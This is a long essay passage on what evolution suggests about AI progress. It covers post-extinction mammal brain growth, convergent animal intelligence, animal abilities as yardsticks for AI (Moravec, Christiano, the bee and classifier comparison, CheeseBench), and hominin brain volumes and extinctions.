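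In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues used X-ray scans to measure the brain cavities of early mammals. These included 17 new scans of mammals from the Paleocene, the ten million years just after the extinction, for which good skulls had been very scarce. They found that brains became smaller relative to bodies in that period because bodies grew faster. Relative brain size rose only in the Eocene, 56 to 34 million years ago, and did so independently in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and hoofed mammals. Much of the growth was in the neocortex.

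Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the mammals that survived the extinction first filled the niches dinosaurs had left empty, where a larger body was enough. Larger brains became worthwhile when those niches filled up and competition increased. On this account, the extinction gave mammals an opportunity, but the more direct cause of larger brains was competition, which is common.

Some shared cause is still likely. If five groups each had an independent one-in-ten chance of evolving larger brains during the Eocene, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. The groups may have been responding to the same ecological change, so counting them as five independent successes would exaggerate the evidence. Bertrand and colleagues also say that the effects of the extinction are hard to separate from those of the origin of placental mammals, which may have happened at about the same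 time.

Crows fit the asteroid explanation less well. According to *Niche expansion and adaptive divergence in the global radiation of crows*, relative brain size increased with the origin of their genus about 10 million years ago, over 50 million years after the extinction. Bird brains may also have begun changing before the extinction, since *Whence the birds* notes that researchers have linked their remodelling to the origin of flight and to birds' survival of the extinction. Octopus brains leave almost no fossils, so nobody knows when they became large. One guess is that the extinction helped octopuses too, by killing the ammonites and the large marine reptiles.

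Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. Fossil skulls don't show how densely neurons were packed, and *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025) warns that changes in the organisation of the cortex rarely, if ever, show up in casts of the brain cavity. Dinosaur-era mammals may therefore have become cleverer in ways that left no trace. Even if an asteroid helped by removing some competitors, that would be luck in the environment, like the build-up of oxygen, and AI developers don't have to wait for such luck.

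### From crows to people

Animals that behave alike may have very different designs for thinking, and some of those designs may be dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom compare the dead ends to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. The comparison is imperfect because octopuses and crows are much more versatile than a chess program, but that versatility doesn't guarantee that evolution could build on their designs to produce greater intelligence.

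A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, sketches how this could happen. It divides intelligence into an easy module, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard one, which appears only by enormous luck. Until the hard module appears and takes over, the easy one works with a crude substitute for it, perhaps a rule of thumb that succeeds in a narrow range of cases. If this is right, many lineages could evolve the easy module and a substitute, and we would see plenty of clever animals even though human intelligence was a fluke. Nobody has identified such a module in the brain. The model is useful mainly for showing that convergent animal intelligence and Hard Intelligence are compatible.

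The three groups also cover different parts of the route from early nervous systems to apes. Octopuses started from the wormlike ancestor but may not match apes. Crows and elephants come closer to apes, but they started from animals that already had a vertebrate brain. To conclude from these cases together that the whole route was easy, we have to assume that an octopus-like brain could have evolved further. If ape-like cognition needs a pallium, and the pallium took great luck to evolve, crows and apes would share that luck, and octopuses would show only how far an animal can get without a pallium.

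With that reservation, the evidence suggests that no extremely difficult step lay between the first simple nervous systems and the brains of crows, elephants and apes. Over that period of more than half a billion years, animals evolved much of what seems relevant to AI, including learning, memory, tool use and some ability to anticipate what others will do. Based on the dates alone, the hard-steps model gave a 45% chance that at least one earlier hard step came after our common ancestor with octopuses, and convergent evolution makes that less likely.

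This stretch leaves out two parts of our history. Everything before the first nervous systems could have required extraordinary luck, though engineers can skip most of it. The transition from ape-like cognition to human intelligence matters more for AI, because no other living lineage has made it. We can't conclude much from the lack of a second case, since humans may have prevented one. The timing of evolution leaves room for one hard step in this transition, and we can't tell from the animals we have studied whether there was one.

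## Animal abilities as yardsticks for AI

Other animals can also help people judge how far AI has come. The human brain has a known size and known abilities, so it can serve as a calibration point, and so can the brains of insects, lizards, mice and apes. If engineers matched these animals' abilities one after another, people could see how fast AI was moving along evolution's route and roughly how much of the route was left.

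### Moravec's schedule

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) based his schedule on the retina, which checks about a million regions of an image for edges and movement ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs at least a hundred instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second. This is a tenth of Cotra's later estimate.

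| Robot's brainpower | MIPS | What Moravec expected of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | Does almost any simple chore, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learns slowly from rewards and penalties |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learns quickly by rehearsing in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million | Abstracts and generalises |

He expected the lizard stage perhaps by 2010 and the human stage by 2040. In his view, robots had already passed several earlier stages. The electronic "tortoises" of around 1950, which circled a lit hutch until their batteries ran low, behaved much like bacteria. A cart that took five hours to cover 30 metres in 1980 was about as capable as a slug, and the corridor-mapping robots of the early 1990s had the brainpower of middling insects.

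In a paper written in 1997, Moravec correctly predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. A high-end graphics card for a home computer now does about $10^{14}$ operations per second. Small robot vacuum cleaners that return to a dock to recharge also arrived much as he described. But the robot he predicted by 2010, which could do almost any simple chore, did not appear by then or for many years afterwards.

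Moravec's one check on the retina estimate was chess. Chess machines reached world-champion level with about a thirtieth of a human brain's power by his measure, and he thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. This is weak support because nobody had measured that efficiency independently.

The estimate fails completely for arithmetic. Computers in the 1950s did the work of thousands of clerks with less computing power than an insect's nervous system. Moravec argued that our ancestors survived by seeing and moving well, so people do sums slowly with neurons suited to other work. The observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. His schedule therefore mainly covered perception and movement, and he expected engineers to add powerful reasoning at the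 end.

### A ladder of computing power

Christiano described a simpler version in a podcast interview. Each tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to roughly one step on a scale from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans. The six steps from insects to humans amount to a millionfold increase in computing power.

Neuron counts fit this only loosely.

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above |
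|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | |
| Frog | 16 million | 16 times |
| Pigeon | 310 million | 19 times |
| Dog | 2.3 billion | 7 times |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 12 times |
| Human | 86 billion | 3 times |
| African elephant | 250 billion | 3 times |

Humans have about 86,000 times as many neurons as honeybees, well short of a million times as many. The increase in brainpower from chimpanzees to humans is also small, yet they differ far more in what they achieve than frogs and pigeons do. Either brainpower doesn't explain that difference, or a little more of it can matter a great deal. The dispute about hominins is over the same question.

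Elephants are a counterexample to the idea that animals with more neurons are more intelligent. They have three times as many neurons as people but have not developed science. Nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. An elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Counting only cortical neurons therefore ranks humans above elephants, but the ranking becomes less useful for forecasting if we choose which neurons to count after seeing which animal is more intelligent.

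Birds are a problem for estimates of computing power based on brain weight. Moravec's rule gives 500,000 MIPS for a 10-gram bird brain and 20 million MIPS for a 400-gram chimpanzee brain. If the bird has much the same abilities as the chimpanzee, as Güntürkün says, the rule can produce estimates that differ fortyfold for brains of similar ability.

### What would a dog-level AI be?

Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris defined dog-level AI as a neural network that would do about as well as a dog if it replaced the brain in a dog's body. It would have to run on four legs, follow scents and get on with other dogs. They pointed out that such a system could still be superhuman at many tasks in other settings.

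Someone else might mean a system that uses as much computation as a dog's brain. Scaling Cotra's figure for the human brain by the number of neurons gives about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second, which a home graphics card exceeds. But having enough computation isn't the same as having a program that can control a dog's body.

Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow would beat humans badly at science and engineering if it were designed for them. We can learn little about this from real crows, because natural selection never favoured crows that could do engineering. Comparing AI systems to animals can therefore make us overestimate or underestimate them. A system with a dog's computing power may be much worse than a dog at what dogs do, but much better at office work.

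### Bees against an image classifier

In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, Eleni Shor, writing as guicost, compared how well bees and AI learn from very few examples. The bee results came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. Each bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture and flew into a chamber from which it could see four more pictures, each with a tube. Only the tube at the matching picture led to sugar solution.

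The bees trained for three days, making about 80 rewarded visits each. During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. Zhang and colleagues then tested them with new pictures that matched the sample only in category, such as star-shaped flowers or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is impressive because nobody had trained them to sort pictures into categories. They also saw the pictures at a very low resolution, which Shor estimated at about 20 by 20 pixels.

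Shor compared the bees with an image classifier that learns each new category from a single example. The classifier was right 72.8% of the time when choosing among five categories. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on a five-way test, and picked this classifier because its accuracy was the closest to theirs. The best classifiers reached about 90%.

The classifier needs about $2 \times 10^7$ operations to classify an image. Shor estimated that the relevant third of a bee's brain does the equivalent of $4 \times 10^9$ operations per second and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to decide. That comes to $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations, a thousand times as many as the classifier needs. On Christiano's ladder, a thousandfold difference corresponds to three grades of animal.

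The comparison favours the classifier in several ways. A bee's brain also has to control flight, navigate and find flowers, whereas the classifier only sorts pictures. The figures leave out the computation used to train the classifier, and bees learn a new task from far fewer examples. Shah guessed that correcting for these differences would reduce the classifier's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 20. Shor thought the uncertainty about brain computation was nearly as large as the difference. Putting the factor of 1,000 directly into Cotra's model moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

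Tests that use still pictures may also miss part of what bees do well. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, a computer model of a bee's brain suggests that bees recognise patterns with very few neurons because their flight movements shape what they see. A classifier that receives a finished picture doesn't have to move to shape its input.

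### Mazes and arenas

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena for testing AI on tasks from animal research. A later paper of the same name, by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), describes the arena as a square 40 times as wide as the agent. The agent has to find food-like rewards among walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes before time runs out. One task tests whether the agent can keep track of something it no longer sees. The agent can't move while a reward drops out of sight behind a wall, and must then go and look for it there.

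A 2020 competition tested agents on 900 such tasks, which their developers had not seen during training. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) reports that the best agents did significantly worse than a human child in seven of the ten categories. The exceptions were retrieving food, internal modelling and a sense of number. These agents were far smaller than today's leading systems, so their results mainly show how AI compared in 2020.

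*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared real mice with simulated agents in matching arenas where a predator punished them with blasts of air. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that brought reward. They headed straight for the goal, while the mice often waited and watched near the entrance, walls and obstacles. The places that mice and agents visited overlapped by only 20.9%. Mice avoided the predator after one bad encounter, whereas the agents usually needed several. According to the paper, mice inherit a caution that took millions of years to evolve, while the agents started from scratch.

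Language models have done much better in mazes made of text. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard rodent experiments into maps of typed characters. The models got the same general instructions for every task and had to discover the goal from rewards alone.

| Subject | Average success |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 38.0% |
| Best model with downloadable parameters | 68.0% |
| Rodents, estimated from published experiments | 78.9% |
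| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |

The largest difference was in a maze with eight arms, four of them baited, where the subject has to remember which arms it has already visited. Rodents succeed about 70% of the time, the best downloadable model 10%, and Claude Opus 4.7 100%.

These figures don't establish that a language model has overtaken a rat. Bugaud tried each task with three styles of map and counted only the best result. The leading models had ten attempts per style, so a model with a true success rate of 80% in every style would score about 90% on average. That inflation is larger than the models' margin over rodents. In the water maze, a real mouse has to find a platform hidden under the surface, but the text map shows the platform as a symbol. The models may also have read about these famous experiments during training. But remembering which arms of a maze have been visited is a real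 skill, and the improvement there, from 10% to 100%, is too large for selective scoring to explain.

A comparison between an animal and a machine is fairer when their senses are similar. The 2025 Mouse vs. AI contest gave agents grey images of 86 by 155 pixels to approximate a mouse's eyesight, according to *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026). But these agents also moved through a simulated world. None of the agents in these comparisons had to balance on a branch or recover from a real fall, so the tests show little about the physical skill that Moravec's schedule was meant to measure.

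### How evolution spent its time

The order in which abilities evolved might show which ones are hard, even without a test. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) dated single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates to 550 million, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. Agriculture, writing and expert knowledge followed within the last 20,000 years. He concluded that language, problem-solving and reason are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive, and that moving and sensing must be harder because they took much longer to evolve.

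Most of those 3.5 billion years passed before animals appeared, and a lack of oxygen may explain much of the delay. But by Brooks's dates, the time from the first vertebrates to the first humans is still about 200 times as long as the time since the first humans.

The time evolution took to complete a step is a reasonable guide to the step's difficulty when the step is easy, meaning that evolution usually completes it well within the time available. Suppose such a step depends on one random event. If it took 500 million years, the average wait for that event is almost certainly longer than 5 million years. A short wait is weaker evidence that the average is short. If the step took 5 million years, that favours an average of 5 million years over one of 500 million by only about 37 to 1.

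If walking and language were both hard steps in evolution, the time each took doesn't show which was harder, because the expected gaps between hard steps are equal even when the steps differ in difficulty.

Brooks's argument also depends on the date from which we measure how long reasoning took to evolve. He counts only the short time since humans appeared. But trilobites could already see and crawl more than 500 million years ago, and of the many lineages that have been able to do both since then, only one developed language and science. If reasoning could have evolved in any animal that could sense and move, it took about as long to evolve as everything else animals can do. If it first required an ape's brain, it took much less time, but then we also need to know how hard it was to evolve an ape's brain.

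Even so, Shulman reached a conclusion close to Brooks's, using the hard-steps model's limit on how many hard steps could have happened recently. If at most one hard step came after the first primates, developers who reached mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI might get little warning before human-level AI. This assumes that AI passes through those levels and that no hard step lay between apes and humans.

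In 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a similar claim about squirrels in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". His argument is more about how animals learn than how long they took to evolve. A squirrel acts, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life, while a language model learns from records of what people said.

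Sutton was answering Patel, who had said that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so anyone trying to replicate intelligence needs to understand what makes humans special. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but still thought this was a small addition to learning by trial and error. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. That seems a lot for systems built on what he had called a veneer, and neither description is based on a measurement.

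### AI took a different route

AI has not acquired abilities in the order that animals evolved them. In 2025, AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 the best systems had saturated some of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. No robot can yet live as a squirrel does, climbing trees, finding its own energy and escaping predators for years without help. Patel pointed out that every mammal keeps learning throughout its life and almost none can do difficult mathematics, whereas AI systems can do difficult mathematics but do not keep learning as mammals do.

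The ladder is wrong if it means that AI must master what insects do before what mice do, and mathematics last. Moravec's schedule got the order wrong too, despite his paradox. He expected human-scale abstract reasoning to grow out of robots that already had a good working model of the physical world, but the reasoning came first.

The ladder could still be right that computing power limits how much a system as efficient as a brain can learn, without determining what it learns. The success in mathematics is consistent with this, since training the largest systems took several hundred times as much computation as Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, but it isn't strong evidence for it. A forecaster who knows only that a system has a monkey's computing power can't predict which skills it will have, such as peeling fruit or proving theorems.

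Training on human output explains much of the reversal. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, including the reasoning behind it, so a language model can start with abilities that appeared late in evolution. There is no comparable record of what a squirrel's nerves and muscles do during a jump. Squirrels inherit much of that skill and practise the rest, but a robot's developers have to obtain it some other way.

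Human data can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In chess and mathematics, a computer can check its own work quickly and millions of times, while a robot learning to handle real objects has to wait for the objects to move. In the same interview, Sutton said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is mostly computation, but that a system has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

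Brooks considered the rival view that symbols were evolution's key invention and that AI researchers could skip the early stages by starting with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots built up from simple reactions to their surroundings. He may have been right about robots, but starting with symbols has worked extremely well for mathematics and software. Those symbols, however, came from people who had bodies and had already connected them to the world.

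Animals are sensible yardsticks for robots, because text helps less with balance and grip. A robot that can do what a lizard does would be progress towards one that can do what a mouse does. But animals are poor yardsticks for how close AI is to human-level reasoning. The lack of a mouse-like robot is no reason to think an AI scientist is far off, nor is skill at mathematics a reason to expect a competent robot plumber soon.

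## How the extinction of other hominins enlarges the apparent gap

The argument that human origins predict a sharp jump in AI begins by comparing people with chimpanzees. But chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives only because all our closer relatives have died out.

In a 2003 lecture, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf said that losing our closest relatives increases the apparent difference between animal and human minds, and that humans probably have a long history of displacing them. In the University of Queensland's *Understanding humans' place in nature* (2013), he points out that only 2,000 generations ago, or about 50,000 years, people still shared the planet with Neanderthals in Europe and tiny "hobbits" on the Indonesian island of Flores. He says the gap may still be growing because people are killing off the great apes. If the great apes die out, our descendants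 will have to compare themselves with monkeys, and will look even more exceptional even if they are no more intelligent than we are.

Suddendorf's book *The Gap* reduces what separates humans from other animals to two capacities, according to Scientific American's *MIND Reviews*. People can imagine situations they aren't perceiving, and they have a strong drive to link their minds with others'. Together these capacities turn communication into language and memory into planning. Suddendorf thinks many extinct hominins had both.

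In *Would we still see ourselves as 'human' if other hominin species hadn't gone extinct?* (The Conversation, 2021), the palaeontologist Nick Longrich reaches the same conclusion from fossils. He counts around 20 known hominin species and suspects there were dozens more. Many were intermediate between us and other apes, so he calls the sharp line between humans and animals "an artefact of extinction".

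### Brain volume with and without the extinct species

Brain volume is a crude measure of ability, but it is one of the few relevant traits researchers can measure in both living and extinct species. Most of the figures below come from the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall's *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023). The ape ranges come from *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers of southern African hominin diversity*, and some of the dates come from *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution*.

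| Species | When it lived | Average volume (ml) | Range (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | 307–461 |
| Gorilla | today | 490 | 372–623 |
| Human | today | 1,330 | at least 1,250–1,730 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 |
| *Homo habilis* | some time between 2.8 and 1.0 million years ago | 609 | 509–687 |
| *Homo erectus* | about 2 million to 300,000 years ago, or later | 959 | 780–1,225 |
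| Neanderthals | at least 200,000 to about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 |

The average human brain is 3.3 times the size of the average chimpanzee's, and the only living apes with brains between those sizes are the larger gorillas. The published range of brain sizes for living people must be too narrow, since it starts only 80 ml below the average, but even a human brain of 1,000 ml would be much larger than any ape's.

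The four extinct species divide this gap into smaller steps. The largest, from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, is a factor of 1.6. There is no step up from Neanderthals to us, since their average was higher than ours. The ranges in the table leave 687 to 780 ml uncovered, but Tattersall lists skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia at 546 to 775 ml and early African relatives of *Homo erectus* at 750 to 900 ml. With those included, the ranges overlap all the way from chimpanzees to humans. The ranges for the early species would probably overlap even more with more fossils, because they are based on only four skulls of *Australopithecus afarensis* and six of *Homo habilis*.

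Some small-brained hominins survived after larger brains evolved. *Homo naledi* lived about 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 560 ml, and *Homo floresiensis*, the "hobbit" of Flores, lived about 100,000 years ago with a brain of 426 ml. Tattersall doubts that either belongs in the genus *Homo*, but whatever their genus, hominins with brains of under 600 ml and over 1,200 ml were alive at the same time. An observer then would have seen no clear line between apes and people.

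### What the intermediate species could do

Hominins were making simple stone tools by 3.3 million years ago, which Tattersall says no great ape today can do. Yet the toolmakers' brains were hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, and hominin brains didn't start growing quickly until more than a million years later.

The next big advance was the handaxe, which appeared 1.8 to 1.7 million years ago, after tools had stayed much the same for about 700,000 years. Its makers worked both sides of the stone into a symmetrical shape, according to Weber (2023) in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*. Untrained people today struggle to do this, and it is hard to teach without words. Weber cites a proposal that early hominins copied one another too inaccurately to improve their tools, and that handaxes became possible only with teaching and a simple form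 of language. This would fit the idea that culture can build up only once copying is accurate enough. But even if there was such a threshold, our ancestors were still a very long way from science when they crossed it.

Evidence of fire is harder to interpret because landscapes also burn naturally. *The discovery of fire by humans* describes two sites in Kenya, about 1.5 million years old, with burnt sediment or baked clay near stone tools. At one, a nearby natural fire could have baked the clay. Even if hominins used fire at these sites, they may have taken it from a wildfire, which requires less understanding than lighting a fire. *Geochemical Evidence for the Control of Fire by Middle Palaeolithic Hominins* notes that some researchers think only modern humans could make fire at will.

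Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018), in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, argued that Neanderthals could make fire too. They examined dozens of French handaxes from about 50,000 years ago and found wear like the marks they made themselves by striking similar tools with pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks. *Use it or lose it* objects that the tools had no traces of pyrite, that other things could have caused the wear, and that the person who made the comparison marks knew what result the team needed.

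A discovery at Barnham in Suffolk partly answers these critics, because it includes the pyrite. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) describes a patch of heated clay, handaxes shattered by heat and two small pieces of pyrite, all more than 400,000 years old. Josh Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, reports that the ground burned repeatedly and that pyrite doesn't occur naturally in the area, so somebody presumably brought it. Barnham has no human fossils, but a skull of about the same age from Swanscombe, another English site, is almost certainly an early Neanderthal. The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals too, since our own species was still evolving in Africa. Two pieces of pyrite from one site can't show how common the skill was, or whether people lost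 it and rediscovered it.

Symbolic objects would be the best evidence of minds like ours. Longrich writes that Neanderthals made jewellery from shells, teeth and eagle talons, painted in caves and buried their dead. He also argues that Neanderthal genes could survive in living people only if children of mixed parentage grew up and had children of their own, which suggests that both groups treated these children as human. He admits that much of his picture of Neanderthal life is speculative. A necklace is good evidence that its owner cared about appearance or status, but it doesn't show whether she could have learned geometry.

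### Did brains grow gradually?

Intermediate species could still have evolved in a few abrupt steps. Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, looked for such steps in 285 skulls from 21 species. If brains grew only when a new species appeared, early and late members of the same species should have brains about the same size. So they compared skulls within and between species, allowing for body size and ancestry.

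Dates, body weights and species labels are often uncertain, and 184 of the skulls had no body weight of their own. Puschel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, filling in different plausible values each time. They consistently found that brains grew over time within species. This growth was faster within later species. They found no separate trend over time from one species to the next, and the number of times a lineage had split didn't predict its brain size.

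This is good evidence against a history of sudden enlargements separated by long periods of no change. But only eight species were represented by more than ten skulls, so the early part of the pattern is uncertain. A trend within a species might also hide small replacements, if populations with larger brains repeatedly took over from others.

Tattersall instead calls the growth in brain size episodic and irregular, and thinks at least three lineages of *Homo* evolved larger brains independently. If he is right about the lineages, larger brains were probably not a fluke by that stage, although the lineages shared a recent ancestor and may have inherited from it unlikely traits that made the growth possible.

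Weber fitted straight lines to the brain volumes of 193 fossils and found that the rate of growth changed about 2.1 million years ago and again about 113,000 years ago. Straight lines fitted to a smoothly accelerating curve also meet at corners, so this doesn't show that brains suddenly became larger on those dates. Weber warns that large changes look like leaps in hindsight. Computing has developed through countless small improvements over the last century, but an archaeologist 40,000 years from now would probably see a single jump.

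In *The ten-million-year explosion* (2023), Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues tried to estimate general cognitive ability itself. They scored living primates on how often researchers had reported five kinds of behaviour: using tools, extracting hidden food, innovating, learning from others and deceiving them. They then worked out how the scores of 68 living species varied with brain volume, and used that relationship to estimate scores for 68 extinct primates. *Australopithecus afarensis* scored 1.3 standard deviations above the primate average, *Homo habilis* 2.0, *Homo erectus* 3.6, modern humans 5.1 and Neanderthals 5.3.

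For extinct species, these figures are brain volumes converted to another scale, so they are not independent evidence of rising intelligence. Neanderthals score higher than us only because their brains were bigger. The human score is also estimated from brain volume, by applying the formula to brains nearly three times as large as any it was based on. Even among living primates, the formula can be badly wrong. Gorillas score 0.02 based on their behaviour, but the formula gives 1.5 to the extinct *Paranthropus robustus*, which had almost the same brain volume. Tufted capuchins, with brains of 67 ml, score higher than bonobos, with brains of 341 ml.

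Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues concluded that ability evolved in bursts, because differences in the scores matched the number of times lineages had split more closely than they matched time. This seems to contradict the result from the 285 skulls, but the "explosion" in their title lasted ten million years. The comparison within species is also the better test for hominins, because an analysis with one value per species can't detect growth within a species.

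### Why no other hominin is left

What killed the other hominins doesn't change the size of the gap between humans and other living species, but it does affect whether observers on other planets would usually see a similar gap.

If a highly capable species normally displaces its relatives, most observers will find no near equals. The same pre-emption may explain why some much older transitions look unique. Among hominins, displacement would also widen the gap more than random extinctions would, because the relatives most like the successful species need the same food and shelter and so suffer most from the competition. This could explain why chimpanzees, which live on fruit in forests, survived when Neanderthals did not.

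Suppose a species begins to spread while five related species are alive, and each of the five has a 95% chance of dying out before the spreading species develops science. The chance that all five die out by then is 77%. If each has an 80% chance instead, the figure falls to 33%. Being alone is therefore unsurprising if displacement is nearly complete, and we can't infer from it that no other lineage came close. Fossils already show that Neanderthals came close to us in brain size and toolmaking. We can't know whether they would eventually have developed science, because our own species took about 300,000 years to do so and Neanderthals died out before then.

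The case that *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction is stronger for Neanderthals than for most other hominins. Neanderthals and their ancestors had survived several ice ages, then vanished around the time *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. According to Scientific American's *Why Is Homo sapiens the Sole Surviving Member of the Human Family?*, we were the only hominins left by about 40,000 years ago. Longrich thinks our species was probably responsible for the extinctions, but notes that they took hundreds of thousands of years in all. He infers that our advantage was subtle, and suspects that we were more playful and less aggressive rather than more intelligent.

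The magazine Sapiens suggests that spear throwers, fine needles for fitted clothing, stored food and hunting with domesticated wolves helped our species survive, along with some luck. The oldest known spear throwers and undisputed dogs are younger than the last Neanderthals, so those two are unlikely to explain why Neanderthals died out.

Other researchers point to climate change and small populations, and *Geochemical Evidence for the Control of Fire by Middle Palaeolithic Hominins* says the reasons remain unclear. Interbreeding complicates the matter, because some Neanderthals joined our ancestors' groups and left descendants. These explanations can all be partly true. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 1% each generation will be gone in about 23,000 years. Competition, cold or inbreeding could each cause a decline this slow, and archaeologists would struggle to tell which did.

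Large-brained species may also be more vulnerable to extinction, because they grow up slowly and have few young, and so recover slowly from disasters. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found that primate species with higher scores tended to persist for less time. The scores of extinct species come from brain volume, so this is a finding about large brains, but it suggests that hominins might have died out often even without a superior rival.

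Our species didn't displace *Australopithecus* or *Homo habilis*, which were gone long before we evolved. If displacement has a long history, as Suddendorf proposes, earlier members of *Homo* must also have displaced their relatives, and there is much less evidence for that. Pre-emption by *Homo sapiens* can explain why we have no near equals today, but not why most species with brains of around 600 ml had already disappeared.

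Most ape species also died out, and humans didn't cause their extinction. Apes spread through Europe and Asia during the Miocene, between 23 and 5 million years ago. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues describe how the climate then cooled and temperate forest replaced subtropical forest in Europe, while Africa and parts of Asia remained refuges. The apes that died out included several species of *Dryopithecus*, with brains of about 290 to 320 ml. Today's few great apes are the remnant of a much larger group, so we should expect wide gaps between them even if evolution was always gradual.

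### What extinction cannot change

Extinction widens the gap between living species, but it does not affect how much our own lineage has changed in the 6 or 7 million years since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Brain volume would still have roughly quadrupled if every intermediate species were alive today.

If brains grew from about 350 ml, the size in the earliest hominin skulls, to 500 ml in the first 5 million years, their doubling time was about 10 million years. They took another 2.1 million years to reach about 1,440 ml, Weber's combined average for Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, which is a doubling time of 1.4 million years. At the earlier rate of about 30 ml per million years, the later growth would have taken some 30 million years. Growth accelerated greatly, but this was not a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts looks for, because the increase was spread over tens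 of thousands of generations rather than made in one advance.

The fossils therefore weaken the claim that a single leap took our ancestors from chimpanzee-like minds to human ones. They also count against the idea that intermediate stages of human intelligence are useless. *Homo erectus* lived for well over a million years with a brain about two-thirds the size of ours, so its abilities were enough for it to survive. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI will be useful well before it matches people, though being useful for survival on the savannah is very different from being useful for office work.

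All of this is compatible with the claim that evolution went from apes to humans quickly, compared with the time it took to produce apes. It is also compatible with the view that a small improvement in ability can have enormous consequences. The extinction of the Neanderthals is an example, if Longrich is right that our advantage over them was subtle. Their extinction doesn't show that we were vastly more intelligent, since even a 1% disadvantage in each generation would have been enough to eliminate them.

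The fossils also don't explain a more recent change. Tattersall gives an average brain volume of 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, and 1,330 ml today. People have invented farming, writing and science since then, while their brains became about 11% smaller. Tattersall thinks modern thought began when people whose brains were already capable of language invented language, which he sees as a departure from the long trend towards larger brains. That transition could have been sudden, and a series of skulls would not reveal it. Alternatively, people may have been capable of science all along and needed a long time to accumulate enough knowledge.

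Living Neanderthals would help us distinguish between these explanations. If their children could learn algebra in our schools, most of the difference between their achievements and ours would have to come from culture. If they couldn't, despite brains as large as ours, some fairly small change in how the brain works must have mattered a great deal.

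## Whether observers would see a sudden transition in any case

A small change in the brain may have mattered a great deal in human evolution, but people might believe this even if it were false, because they belong to the species that came out ahead and are looking back soon after it did. A sudden-looking history is evidence that intelligence has a threshold, past which a slightly better mind can do enormously more, only if observers would be less likely to see such a history without a threshold.

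Three things could make a gradual history look sudden. Evolution had to finish before a deadline, observers look back soon after their species became able to do so, and they judge by what their own species does best. Carter and Hanson worked out how a deadline affects the timing of evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom applied their results to AI. Published arguments about hindsight and the choice of measure are mostly about other questions, so applying them to the apparent speed of human evolution goes beyond what their authors claim. The probabilities in the worked example below are assumptions, not published estimates.

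### Deadlines

On planets where observers evolve in time, the improbable steps happen far faster than they usually would, like the hard locks in Hanson's example. The inhabitants will therefore overestimate how fast evolution usually is.

But the selection effect can't explain why the human line changed so much in the last 6 million years, since more than one hard step is very unlikely to have happened in that time. Shulman and Bostrom add that it could not have sped up the evolution of intelligence uniformly over the last few billion years, because that would have required hundreds or thousands of lucky steps.

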